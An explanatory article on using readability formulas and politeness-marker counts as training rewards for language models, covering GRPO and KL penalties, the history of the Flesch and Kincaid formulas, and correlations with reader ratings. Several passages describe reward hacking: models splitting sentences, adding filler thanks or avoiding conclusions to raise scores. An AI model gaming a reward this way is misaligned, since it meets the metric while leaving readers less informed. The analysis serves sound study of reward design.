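# Readability and Politeness Scores as Training Rewards for Language Models

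## Why text is rewarded by rule, and how the training works

A readability score estimates how hard a text is to read. A program computes it from surface features, usually the length of sentences and words. A politeness score can be computed similarly, by counting phrases such as "thank you" and "please". Publishers and public bodies have long used readability formulas to check human-written documents. Some developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now use both kinds of score as rewards. A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output and pushes the model to increase. Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, rewarded short sentences and common words to train a model that rewrites scientific abstracts for the public. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, rewarded a low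 reading grade and polite phrases to train a model that explains mortgage decisions to applicants.

Developers use such scores because most writing, unlike a maths problem, has no answer key. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes a model that had to put its final answer to maths problems in a box, where a short program could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. No comparable program can determine whether a paragraph is clear. DeepSeek's researchers concede that dependable rewards are hard to build for writing, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, attribute this to the lack of unambiguous ground truth.

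Training a model to solve maths problems doesn't necessarily make its writing readable. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, only on problems with checkable answers. Its accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a crude rule that calculates the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language and adds it to the reward. Performance on the problems dropped slightly, but DeepSeek kept the rule because it made the text more readable.

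### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different texts. Reinforcement learning uses that variety. The training program sends the model a prompt, collects some outputs and scores them. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make high-scoring outputs a little more likely and low-scoring ones a little less likely. It repeats this with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds.

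Left alone, this loop can carry a model a long way from the sensible prose it started with. Most developers therefore charge it for drifting. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote it into the reward like this:

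reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

Suppose training has made a letter eight times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β at 0.05 the penalty lowers the letter's score by about 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from producing only one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those they had built their reward on.

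How firmly the penalty restrains a model varies a lot. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the formula's "starting model" with the latest version every 400 steps. The formula in Cheng and colleagues measures distance from the model that wrote the current batch of outputs. Arrangements like these slow the drift but don't limit how far it can eventually go.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of outputs and updating the model on it several times. PPO removes the gain from shifting any probability by more than a set fraction (20%, say) per batch. For language models, developers usually train a second network alongside the main model to predict the reward, and the main model learns from the difference between the actual and predicted rewards.

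That second network is often about as large as the model itself, which makes PPO hungry for memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the predictor and compares each output with others for the same prompt. Take four drafts of a letter to a mortgage applicant. Under the rule in Cheng and colleagues, a draft earns one point if it reads at or below eighth-grade level, and up to one more for polite phrases. Say the drafts come out as follows:

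| Draft | Reward | Reward minus the mean of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and curt | 0 | −1 |
| Plain and curt | 1 | 0 |
| Dense and courteous | 1 | 0 |
| Plain and courteous | 2 | +1 |

The model learns from the advantages in the last column. Training makes the plain, courteous draft more likely and the dense, curt one less likely, and it doesn't push the other two either way. Every token in the plain, courteous draft gets the same push, including tokens that had nothing to do with its score. The plain, curt draft and the dense, courteous one get the same score, though an applicant trying to find out why the bank refused them might find the plain one more useful.

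If all four drafts earn 1, the mean is 1, every advantage is 0, and the scores don't change the model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the KL penalty can still change it. If the pass mark for a readability reward is an eighth-grade reading level, four college-level drafts all earn 0, even if one is much plainer than the rest. Once every draft passes, the reward stops having any effect, which may be what the developer wants. A reward equal to the raw score will nearly always differ between drafts, so it keeps pushing the model toward plainer text long after the text is plain enough.

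The original GRPO has one more step: it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. For rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this step as a source of bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts whose outputs score nearly alike. Suppose four drafts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. Under the politeness rule, one extra "please" in a forty-token letter is enough to add that 0.1. Subtracting the mean gives the best draft an advantage of 0.075, but dividing by the standard deviation raises it to 1.73, more than the 1.41 that the plain, courteous letter got. Cheng and colleagues only subtract the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO and two popular variants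 differ in how they treat the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

### Rules and learned rewards

This training method works the same way wherever the score comes from. Stiennon and colleagues learned their score from people's choices. Labellers read two summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The researchers gathered about 65,000 such comparisons, which took thousands of hours of paid labour. They then trained a reward model, a second language model that gives each summary a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the labellers' choice. Equal numbers mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring summary, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model then replaced the labellers during PPO. People preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written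 ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples.

A rule-based reward comes from a fixed formula, word list or program rather than a model trained on human preferences. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, counts format checks and evaluation metrics as rule-based rewards, so readability formulas also qualify.

Researchers who choose rules for text mostly cite cost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rankings by human readers would be high quality, but judged them far more expensive than a formula. They add that readability is easier to quantify than something as vague as "human preference". Cheng and colleagues note that lenders rarely keep large collections of written explanations labeled for quality, which a rule doesn't require. Speed also matters because every draft has to be scored during training. *RL4F*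 (2023) used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, partly because it is quick to compute. Jiang and colleagues report that their rule-based checks took 0.71% more computing than assigning rewards at random. Rules are also easy to inspect. Anyone who doubts a readability score can recount the words by hand, whereas a reward model computes its score from millions or billions of parameters.

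Another argument for rules, that they are hard to exploit, does not carry over to writing. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and the laboratory avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models in training exploit them. But those rules check maths answers and run code, and a correct answer is more or less what the developer wants. A readability formula checks sentence length, and hardly anyone wants short sentences for their own sake. DeepSeek used a learned reward for creative writing.

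Results for rule-based text rewards depend heavily on the rule. Jiang and colleagues trained the same small model with GRPO on several rewards and averaged its results over five tests of open-ended answers. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, gave 23.8, and a learned reward model gave 28.8. Their own checks, which look for key terms and stylistic features of good reference answers, gave 31.1, but a language model had to write those checks in advance for every prompt. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a case where a rule did poorly. Models trained with an answer checker scored 30% to 35% on a test of everyday requests, while one trained on chat prompts with a learned reward scored 61%.

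### Proxies and what breaks them

Sentence length is a proxy for clarity, meaning an easily measured stand-in for it. Researchers usually describe the quality of a proxy with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To calculate it, researchers express each text's score and clarity rating as standard deviations from their averages, multiply the two, and average the products over all the texts. The result runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

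Kendall's coefficient uses only the order of the texts. It is the share of all possible pairs on which the score and the rating put the same text ahead, minus the share on which they put different texts ahead. Four texts make six pairs, so five agreements and one disagreement give 4/6, or 0.67. On a grade-level formula a lower number means an easier text, so either coefficient will be negative when the formula agrees well with clarity ratings.

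Both coefficients describe one collection of texts and can change when the texts change. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs when the summaries came from models that had only imitated human examples. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. ROUGE was not that model's reward, so gaming does not explain the drop. The summaries had improved, and word overlap no longer distinguished the better ones from the worse ones.

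Training on the score itself creates a worse problem, described by Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score tends to go with real quality early in training, but later the model tends to reach unfamiliar kinds of output where superficial features dominate the score.

In ordinary prose, short sentences tend to come from writers who take care to help the reader. These writers also choose familiar words, put the main point first and explain what they mean, so a readability formula that counts short sentences usually favors clear writing. Training a model to raise that count can produce short sentences without the other qualities. For example, a lender's model might, before training, write "We declined your application because your monthly debts take up more than half of your income."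 After training, it might write "We said no. It was the debts. They are too big. Half is the line." Any formula based on sentence and word length will rate the second version as easier, even though it omits that the limit is half of the applicant's income.

This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not achieve what it was meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in which the reward counted surface features of legal writing. After training, the model's answers contained more citations and jargon and hardly ever committed to a conclusion, so the score rose although the answers were no better. The paper also proves that if such a reward carries no penalty for abstaining, never committing is the best possible strategy. Learned rewards can be hacked too. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized heavily against an early reward model, the summaries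 improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true goal across the behaviour of some ordinary "base" system, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true goal worse off than under the base system. This definition is stricter than the usual one, because it excludes a model that chops up sentences and leaves readers exactly as confused as before. The paper's clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely, but everyone on the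 ramps waited indefinitely, and the measure of total commuting time was about 25 times worse than with ordinary driving.

A KL penalty fixed that case, and commutes ended up better than at the start. It also helped when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model, with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. The true score was 16.4 before training, 9.2 after training without a penalty and 16.8 with one. In a simulation of insulin dosing, however, the KL penalty prevented disaster but did not improve on the base system. Their theory supports a different penalty, which rises more steeply as outputs become unusual. The strength required falls only slowly as the proxy's correlation with the true reward improves. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 needs 87% of the penalty that a nearly worthless one would need, and even one with a correlation of 0.9 needs 44%. The experimental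 results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the best strength for each was chosen using the true reward. A developer who has only a readability score can't do that without asking readers.

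## What readability and politeness scores count

Nearly every readability formula combines two averages, one for the length of the sentences and one for the length or difficulty of the words. The best known comes from Rudolf Flesch, an Austrian lawyer who fled to the United States in 1938 and became a writing consultant. Flesch published the Flesch Reading Ease score in 1948:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

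Higher scores mean easier text. In *How to Write Plain English*, Flesch set 60 as the minimum for plain English. He reported averages of 92 for comics, 65 for Reader's Digest, 39 for the New York Times and 10 for a standard car insurance policy, and a score of −6 for the US tax code.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade uses the same two counts with other weights and expresses the result as a US school grade, so lower means easier:

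Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Automated Readability Index (ARI) also gives a grade, but it counts characters instead of syllables:

Grade = 0.50 × (words ÷ sentences) + 4.71 × (characters ÷ words) − 21.43

Dale-Chall replaces word length with the percentage of words missing from a list of 3,000 that most American fourth-graders knew. Gunning Fog adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables and multiplies the sum by 0.4. Coleman-Liau uses characters per word and sentences per hundred words. *A Survey on Text Simplification* (2020) lists it among the common indices.

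Researchers have tried many more than two inputs. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004), a history that mostly defends the formulas, describes how William Gray and Bernice Leary began in 1935 with 228 features that might make a book hard for adults. No single countable feature correlated with difficulty above 0.52, and a formula combining five of them reached a correlation of 0.645. More features add little because they overlap. Writers who use long sentences also tend to use rare words and many prepositional phrases, so one measure of vocabulary and one of sentence length can substitute for the rest.

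Flesch also argued that readers form a tentative idea of what the words mean and settle on a meaning only at a major punctuation mark, so a long sentence makes them hold more of these ideas in mind. He thought the prefixes and suffixes in a word like "unmistakably" add similar mental work. If he was right, long sentences cause difficulty rather than just accompany it, so shortening them should help.

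### How the weights were fitted

Flesch took his difficulty data from children's results on the McCall-Crabbs Standard Test Lessons in Reading, which contain 376 passages with eight questions each, for grades 3 to 7. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, explain that Flesch chose weights to predict the grade of the children who got at least 75% of a passage's questions right. According to DuBay, the resulting score correlates 0.70 with the lessons, so it accounts for about half of the variation in their difficulty. Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981), in *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, object that McCall and Crabbs intended the lessons as practice exercises, not as a measure of text difficulty.

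The Navy wanted a readability formula for sailors, so in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 Navy personnel at four technical schools, most of them recent high-school graduates. Each sailor took a standard reading test, which gave a reading grade, and then a cloze test, which involved filling in the blanks in passages with every fifth word deleted. Each sailor worked through nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. A passage counted as ninth-grade, for example, if half of the sailors who read at that level filled in at least 35% of its blanks correctly. Earlier research had equated a 35% cloze score with about 75% on multiple-choice questions. Kincaid and colleagues then used regression to find the weights that brought the formula's predictions closest to the data.

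The coefficients 0.39 and 11.8 in the Flesch-Kincaid formula come from 18 data points. Kincaid and colleagues list all of them, so the fit can be checked. On these passages the formula misses the grade implied by the sailors' answers by 2.1 grades on average, and by more than one grade on 13 of the 18, although the same report describes readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. The formula put a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3, but sailors reading at grade 5.8 could understand it, presumably because they already knew a good deal about saluting. It put a passage on fibre rope at grade 11.8, but understanding that one took a reading grade of 16.1.

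The new formulas also scored text 1 to 1.5 grades lower than the old ones. Kincaid and colleagues had predicted something like this, because sailors know the vocabulary of Navy manuals. Mortgage applicants don't know the vocabulary of lending that well, so a loan letter may be harder for them to read than its Flesch-Kincaid grade suggests.

ARI was fitted to the grade labels of textbooks, without testing any readers. In *Automated Readability Index*, Smith and Senter (1967) used 24 reading textbooks from the Cincinnati schools, three for each level from primer to seventh grade. Typists copied up to 20 pages of each on an electric typewriter that counted keystrokes, words and sentences. Smith and Senter then fitted the weights to the grade labels, which the publishers and the school system had assigned, and got a correlation of 0.98. That is far higher than Flesch's 0.70, but predicting a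 label is much easier than predicting whether a child understands. The people who assigned the labels had probably looked at sentence length and vocabulary too. Smith and Senter warned that the match with grades holds only up to seventh grade, and partly for that reason they recommended a version of the index that doesn't give a grade.

Readability formulas also seem more accurate when they are tested on texts that vary widely in difficulty. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, cite a 1966 study by John Bormuth in which text features explained 80% to 85% of the variation in readers' results. In a replication that used only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them, the figure was 20% to 40%. Ranking two texts meant for the same class is much harder than telling a primer from a physics textbook. Using a formula as a reward is harder still,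 because GRPO compares several drafts written for the same prompt.

The same grade means different things in different formulas. DuBay explains that Gunning calibrated the Fog formula to readers who answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly, while Dale and Chall required only half. *Readability Formulas* (UXmatters, 2019), a critique by the usability specialists Caroline Jarrett and Ginny Redish, notes that Fog sometimes rates a text three grades higher than other formulas do. A reward for "eighth-grade level" therefore requires much plainer writing under some formulas than under others.

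### Cutting one sentence into three

A 30-word sentence that averages 1.6 syllables a word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × 1.6 − 15.59 = 15.0, roughly the third year of university. Splitting it into three ten-word sentences without changing a word lowers the first term from 11.7 to 3.9 and the grade to 7.2. Keeping the sentence whole but using shorter words, with an average of 1.4 syllables, lowers the grade only to 12.6.

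| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Reading Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 30 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| Same words, three sentences | 10 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 61.3 |
| One sentence, shorter words | 30 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 57.9 |
| One sentence, one-syllable words only | 30 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 91.8 |

Adding two full stops lowers the grade more than any change of vocabulary could. A 30-word sentence made entirely of one-syllable words still gets a grade of 7.9, compared with 7.2 for the version with the extra full stops.

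Reading Ease ranks the same edits differently. On that scale, cutting the average number of syllables per word by 0.1 has the same effect as cutting the average sentence by 8.3 words. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, it has the same effect as cutting only 3.0 words. A developer who switches between the two scores therefore changes how strongly training rewards shorter words relative to shorter sentences. Like Flesch-Kincaid, ARI favours shorter sentences, and cutting the average from 30 words to ten lowers its score by ten grades.

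A model can also lower the grade by adding short sentences and leaving the hard one unchanged. If a letter consists of the original 30-word sentence followed by "We care. We know. Thank you.", it has 36 words, 54 syllables and four sentences, and its grade is 5.6. This padding lowers the grade by more than cutting the sentence did, but the reader still has to read the same 30 words. The lowest possible grade is −3.4, for a text of one-syllable words with a full stop after each.

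Kincaid and colleagues point out that anyone rewriting a text to suit a formula can cut sentences in two, whereas word length is harder to manipulate mechanically. Two military formulas of the time left sentence length out, which they count as an advantage for rewriting. They kept sentence length in their own formulas because it improved the predictions. In one formula they refitted, adding it raised the share of variation explained from 41.6% to 57.6%. Including sentence length was sensible for grading finished manuals, but it is much less clearly sensible for a reward, because a feature that helps predict difficulty in text that wasn't written to suit the formula may also be the easiest to manipulate.

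Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how easily crude edits can lower a text's grade-level score. They applied six such edits to the output of five programs that simplify text and recalculated the scores, averaging over 100 random repetitions. The output of one program, Dress-Ls, started at grade 5.02. Inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered it to 1.42, replacing the longest word in each sentence with "the" lowered it to 3.62, and doing both lowered it to 0.16. The random full stops barely changed SARI, which compares the output with both the original text and human simplifications. It went from 0.363 to 0.361, while BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.195. With full stops inserted in just 10% of the sentences, BLEU barely changed either, and Dress-Ls would have overtaken its rivals on grade while keeping its lead on SARI and BLEU. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*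 (2025), a survey, cites this experiment when it advises caution with the Flesch formulas.

A KL penalty would discourage full stops in the middle of a phrase, because the starting model gives them a very low probability. But good writers often put a full stop before "and" or "but", so the starting model gives those a decent probability and the penalty for them is small.

Flesch recommended this edit. He told writers who wanted a higher score to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing", turn subordinate clauses into sentences, and not worry if many of these began with "And" or "But". The advice assumes a human writer who would notice if the text stopped making sense. Bruce and colleagues make this assumption explicit: one of their conditions for using a formula is that the text is "honestly written", meaning that the writer was trying to communicate something and not to satisfy the formula.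 A model trained on the formula fails this condition because its training rewards it for satisfying the formula.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The Flesch reading ease formula gives "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "John hates Mary" the same score, because it uses only the total numbers of words, syllables and sentences. Shuffling the words within each sentence of a contract would not change its score. Replacing "because" with "although" in a refusal letter would change the reasoning but not the score, since both words have two syllables.

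Connecting words often disappear when someone splits a sentence in two. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a school text about trees, which an editor had adapted to fit the formulas. In the original, a burned tree will heal its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". The editor ended the sentence at "wounds" and started another with "It will grow new bark". By my count of the full sentences, the grade drops from 8.3 to 3.3. The word "by" showed that growing bark is how the tree heals, and without it the reader has to work that out.

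The formulas are also poor at telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In the UXmatters critique, Jarrett and Redish compare "I wave my hand" with "I waive my rights". Each has four words and four syllables, so both get a Flesch-Kincaid grade of −2.2, though far more readers know "wave" than "waive". ARI separates the two by about 3.5 grades, but only because the second sentence has three more letters. Dale-Chall separates them for a better reason, since "waive" is not on its list of familiar words. But the list can't distinguish the senses of a word, so "cookie" counts as familiar even when it refers to a website's cookie.

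Short words can also be harder than long ones. Anderson and Davison point to long, rare words such as "helplessness" and "unladylike", which most children can work out from their parts. "Tort", the legal term for a civil wrong, has only one syllable, but readers can't work out its meaning that way. Lenders' abbreviations raise a similar problem. Flesch's rules count an abbreviation as one word of one syllable, so "Your DTI is too high" gets a grade of −1.8. "Your debts are too large a share of your income" has the same meaning and is clear to someone who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio, but it gets a higher grade of 1.3. Defining the term as well would take still more words.

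While revising an apartment lease for people who struggled with reading, Redish's team changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which has four syllables instead of seven. The tenants read the new heading more easily, but it alarmed them because they had never heard of promise money. They knew what a security deposit was once they had sounded out the words.

Financial writing has the same problem on a larger scale. Accounting researchers often use the Fog index to measure how readable companies' annual reports are. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Loughran and McDonald (2014) argue that one of its two components, the share of long words, is misspecified, because it counts "company", "management" and "operations" as hard, though anyone who reads annual reports knows them. They argue that the other, sentence length, is difficult to measure because the reports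 are full of lists, tables and abbreviations. They found that the size of the computer file was a better proxy for readability than Fog. This result shows how little Fog contributed as a measure of readability, though file size would be a bad reward because a blank page would get the best score.

A proof from 2026 makes a more general point about long texts. Ehara (2026), in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts*, uses topic models, which treat a document as a series of random draws from a bag of words. The document's mix of topics determines what is in the bag, so a legal document has more "liability" in it and a recipe more "flour". Ehara adds a sentence-end marker to the bag. Call the probability of drawing that marker e, and the average number of syllables per draw σ, with the marker counting as zero. As the document gets longer, its grade settles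 on

0.39 × (1 − e) ÷ e + 11.8 × σ ÷ (1 − e) − 15.59

The first fraction is words per sentence, and the second is syllables per word. If one draw in 21 is a sentence end, for example, sentences average 20 words. By the law of large numbers, both averages approach their expected values over many draws. Here those values depend only on the mix of topics, so the grade does too.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because "topic" in these models includes genre, register and style as well as subject matter, and Ehara notes that an easy vocabulary may really make a text easier. The proof also assumes that sentence ends are generated in the same way as words. To test the result on real documents, Ehara inferred topics from the content words in one half of a document and used them to predict the grade of the other half. The correlation was 0.78 in the Brown corpus, a collection of American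 texts, and 0.88 in the written part of the British National Corpus. On Brown, though, topics barely improved the prediction once it included genre and the average length of the content words.

If the grade is used as a reward, a model can lower it by changing the subject. A loan letter that talks about homes and help instead of interest rates and affordability checks will probably score better, whatever the applicant needed to know. Ehara also proves that a text mixing easy and hard material doesn't generally get the average of the two grades. For example, 300 words in ten-word sentences and 300 words in 30-word sentences make 40 sentences averaging 15 words, not 20. The grade of the combined text is about two below the average of the halves, which is why the padding in the earlier example worked so well.

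### Syllables, semicolons and bullet points

These scores depend on counts that vary between people and between programs. Smith and Senter asked 65 college students to count the syllables in a passage that had 169. The average answer was about 161, with a standard deviation of 17.5, and when the students repeated the task two weeks later, their two counts correlated at only 0.38. This was one reason for basing ARI on keystrokes. Computers count consistently, but each program follows its own rules. According to UXmatters, "2019" may count as one syllable or four, and a semicolon may or may not end a sentence.

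Lists cause the biggest differences in scores. Flesch's instructions include a short list that begins "You qualify if", followed by "You are at least 58 years old" and "Your total household income is under $5,000", with an "and" between the two items. Flesch counts the whole list as one sentence and each number as one syllable, which gives a grade of 7.2. A program that treats the opening and each item as separate sentences gives the same list a grade of 2.5. One that counts a single sentence but counts the numbers' syllables as people pronounce them gives it 11.1.

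*UX and Readability*, by the readability software company Readable, says the company's program counts bullet points as separate sentences, while some other programs count a list as one long sentence. Either method is defensible for checking a web page. In training, the first would reward a model for turning paragraphs into bullets, and the second would penalize it for using a list where a list helps. Smith and Senter said their formula was for continuous prose, not for checklists or operating instructions.

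### Politeness and face

Politeness has no obvious unit to count. Much of the research starts from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), which builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Ordinary communication threatens both. For example, refusing someone a loan threatens their positive face, and asking them for more bank statements threatens their negative face. In this theory, politeness is what people do to soften such threats.

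Brown and Levinson express the size of a threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much the act imposes in their culture. When the threat, W, is small, people can be blunt. As it grows, they turn to compliments and common ground, then to hedges, apologies and indirect requests, then to hints, and finally they may say nothing. The sum is schematic, since nobody has units for D, P or R, but it implies that the right amount of politeness depends on the situation. A long apology before a trivial request can make the hearer suspect that the request isn't trivial, but a reward that rises with every polite phrase would still favor adding more.

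Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Approach to Politeness*, turned parts of this theory into features that a program can detect. They collected requests that Wikipedia editors had made to each other and requests from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each of 10,956 requests on a scale from very impolite to very polite, producing the Stanford Politeness Corpus. The researchers then wrote rules to detect 20 strategies, including thanking, apologising, greeting, hedging and asking with "could you" instead of "can you".

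They reported the average rating of the requests that used each strategy, in standard deviations from the overall mean. Gratitude had the highest average, at +0.87, and apologies averaged +0.36. "Please" averaged +0.49 in the middle of a sentence but −0.30 at the start of one, where it tends to introduce an order. Hedges averaged only +0.14. These ratings are for whole requests, and people who write "thanks" are usually considerate in other ways too, as are people who write short sentences. The averages therefore don't show that adding "thanks" to a rude message would raise its rating by 0.87.

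### Counting polite phrases

The simplest politeness score, marker density, ignores even the position of "please". A program looks for phrases on a fixed list and divides the number of tokens in them by the number of tokens in the text. Take a list that contains "thank you" and "please", count each word as one token, and score this message:

"Thank you for your application. We cannot approve it. Please see the attached page."

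The courteous refusal has 14 words, and three of them belong to markers, so the density is 3/14, or 21%. The insult "Thank you for wasting our time. Please do not write again." scores higher, at 27%, because three of its 11 words belong to markers. The sarcastic "thank you" counts in full. An irrelevant one does too, so "We deny your claim. Thank you." scores 33%.

Dividing by length penalizes explanations. Suppose the lender adds a reason to the first message: "Your monthly debts take up more than half of your income, and our limit is forty percent." Those 17 words contain no markers, so the density falls from 21% to 10%, although most applicants would find the longer message more considerate. Counting markers without dividing by length would remove this penalty, but a model could then raise its score indefinitely by adding more thanks.

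A politeness classifier learns its weights from ratings. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one on the words in each request together with their 20 politeness strategies. It adds up the weights of the features in a text, and a further step can convert the total into a probability that the text is polite. A word like "wasting" can in principle get a negative weight that offsets the "thank you", whereas a list of polite phrases would count only the "thank you". Once the probability reaches 0.98, another "please" can add at most 0.02, while the density of polite phrases can keep rising.

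The classifier labelled 83.8% of the Wikipedia requests and 78.2% of the Stack Exchange requests correctly, compared with 86.7% and 80.9% for people and 50% for guessing. This was an easy version of the task, because the researchers used only the quarter of requests with the highest politeness ratings and the quarter with the lowest. Most business letters would probably fall in the middle half, which they left out. The classifier's probability estimates how likely a text is to belong to the polite group, which isn't the same as how polite it is.

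The classifier was less accurate on a community it wasn't trained on. It was right 67.5% of the time when trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, and 75.4% of the time when trained on Stack Exchange and tested on Wikipedia. The two sites have a lot in common, since strangers write to each other for help on both. A letter refusing someone a mortgage differs much more from the posts on either site, partly because it isn't a request.

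## How the scores compare with people's ratings

A readability formula is a useful reward only if it gives its best scores to the texts that readers find easiest. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested this on plain-language summaries, which explain research to non-experts. They used 60 summaries of ten scientific papers from a dataset by August and colleagues (2024). Experts wrote some, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Annotators rated how easy each summary was to read, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy).

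Cachola and colleagues compared the average ratings with scores from eight formulas. They flipped the sign of the grade-level scores so that a positive correlation always means agreement. They also had five language models rate the same summaries. A model used this way is called a language-model judge.

| Measure | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.16 | 0.08 |
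| Gunning Fog | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Five language-model judges | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.44 |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade accounts for less than 3% of the variation in these ratings. Its Kendall coefficient of 0.08 means that, given two summaries, it rates the one readers found easier as more readable about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cachola and colleagues found that it was the most popular readability measure in the 18 papers on plain-language summaries they surveyed, and they recommend that the field stop using it. According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), language models frequently outperform the formulas, but the formulas still dominate applied research.

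Sixty texts is a small sample, so the order of the formulas in the table is uncertain. The approximate interval for a measured correlation of 0.16 is −0.10 to 0.40, and for 0.37 it is 0.13 to 0.57. The judges' advantage over the formulas is more certain, since the interval for the best judge is 0.36 to 0.71. But that judge still leaves more than two thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, and its correlation is slightly inflated because the researchers tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on these summaries.

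One of the 60 summaries describes a device that detects a lung condition from a patient's breath. Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, and all five judges gave it 4 or 4.5. Its grade level was 13.9 by Flesch-Kincaid, 16.7 by ARI and 18.6 by Gunning Fog, and six of the eight formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary names the condition, acute respiratory distress syndrome, and immediately explains that this is "a very serious lung disease". The long name makes the scores worse, and so does the explanation. The opening sentence has 27 words and 50 syllables, for a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 16.8. Deleting the five-word explanation would lower the grade to 15.0 but leave many readers with a term they don't know.

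### Sentence length as the weak part

Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade use the same two counts, so it is odd that one correlates with the ratings at 0.29 and the other at 0.16. The difference must come from the weights. Relative to word length, sentence length counts nearly three times as much in Flesch-Kincaid as in Reading Ease. ARI also leans heavily on sentence length and did even worse. Coleman-Liau and Dale-Chall lean more on the words and did best. (The exception is Spache, a formula for young children's books, which uses a list of familiar words and reached only 0.13.)

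*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap using 180 summaries from the same source. Its labels record whether an expert science writer prepared each summary to be of low, medium or high complexity, rather than how readers rated it. Reading Ease had a Kendall coefficient of 0.32 with these labels, compared with 0.15 for Flesch-Kincaid. The coefficient for average sentence length alone was −0.15, so the simpler summaries had slightly longer sentences, but this result was not statistically significant. Explaining a term within a sentence makes the sentence longer.

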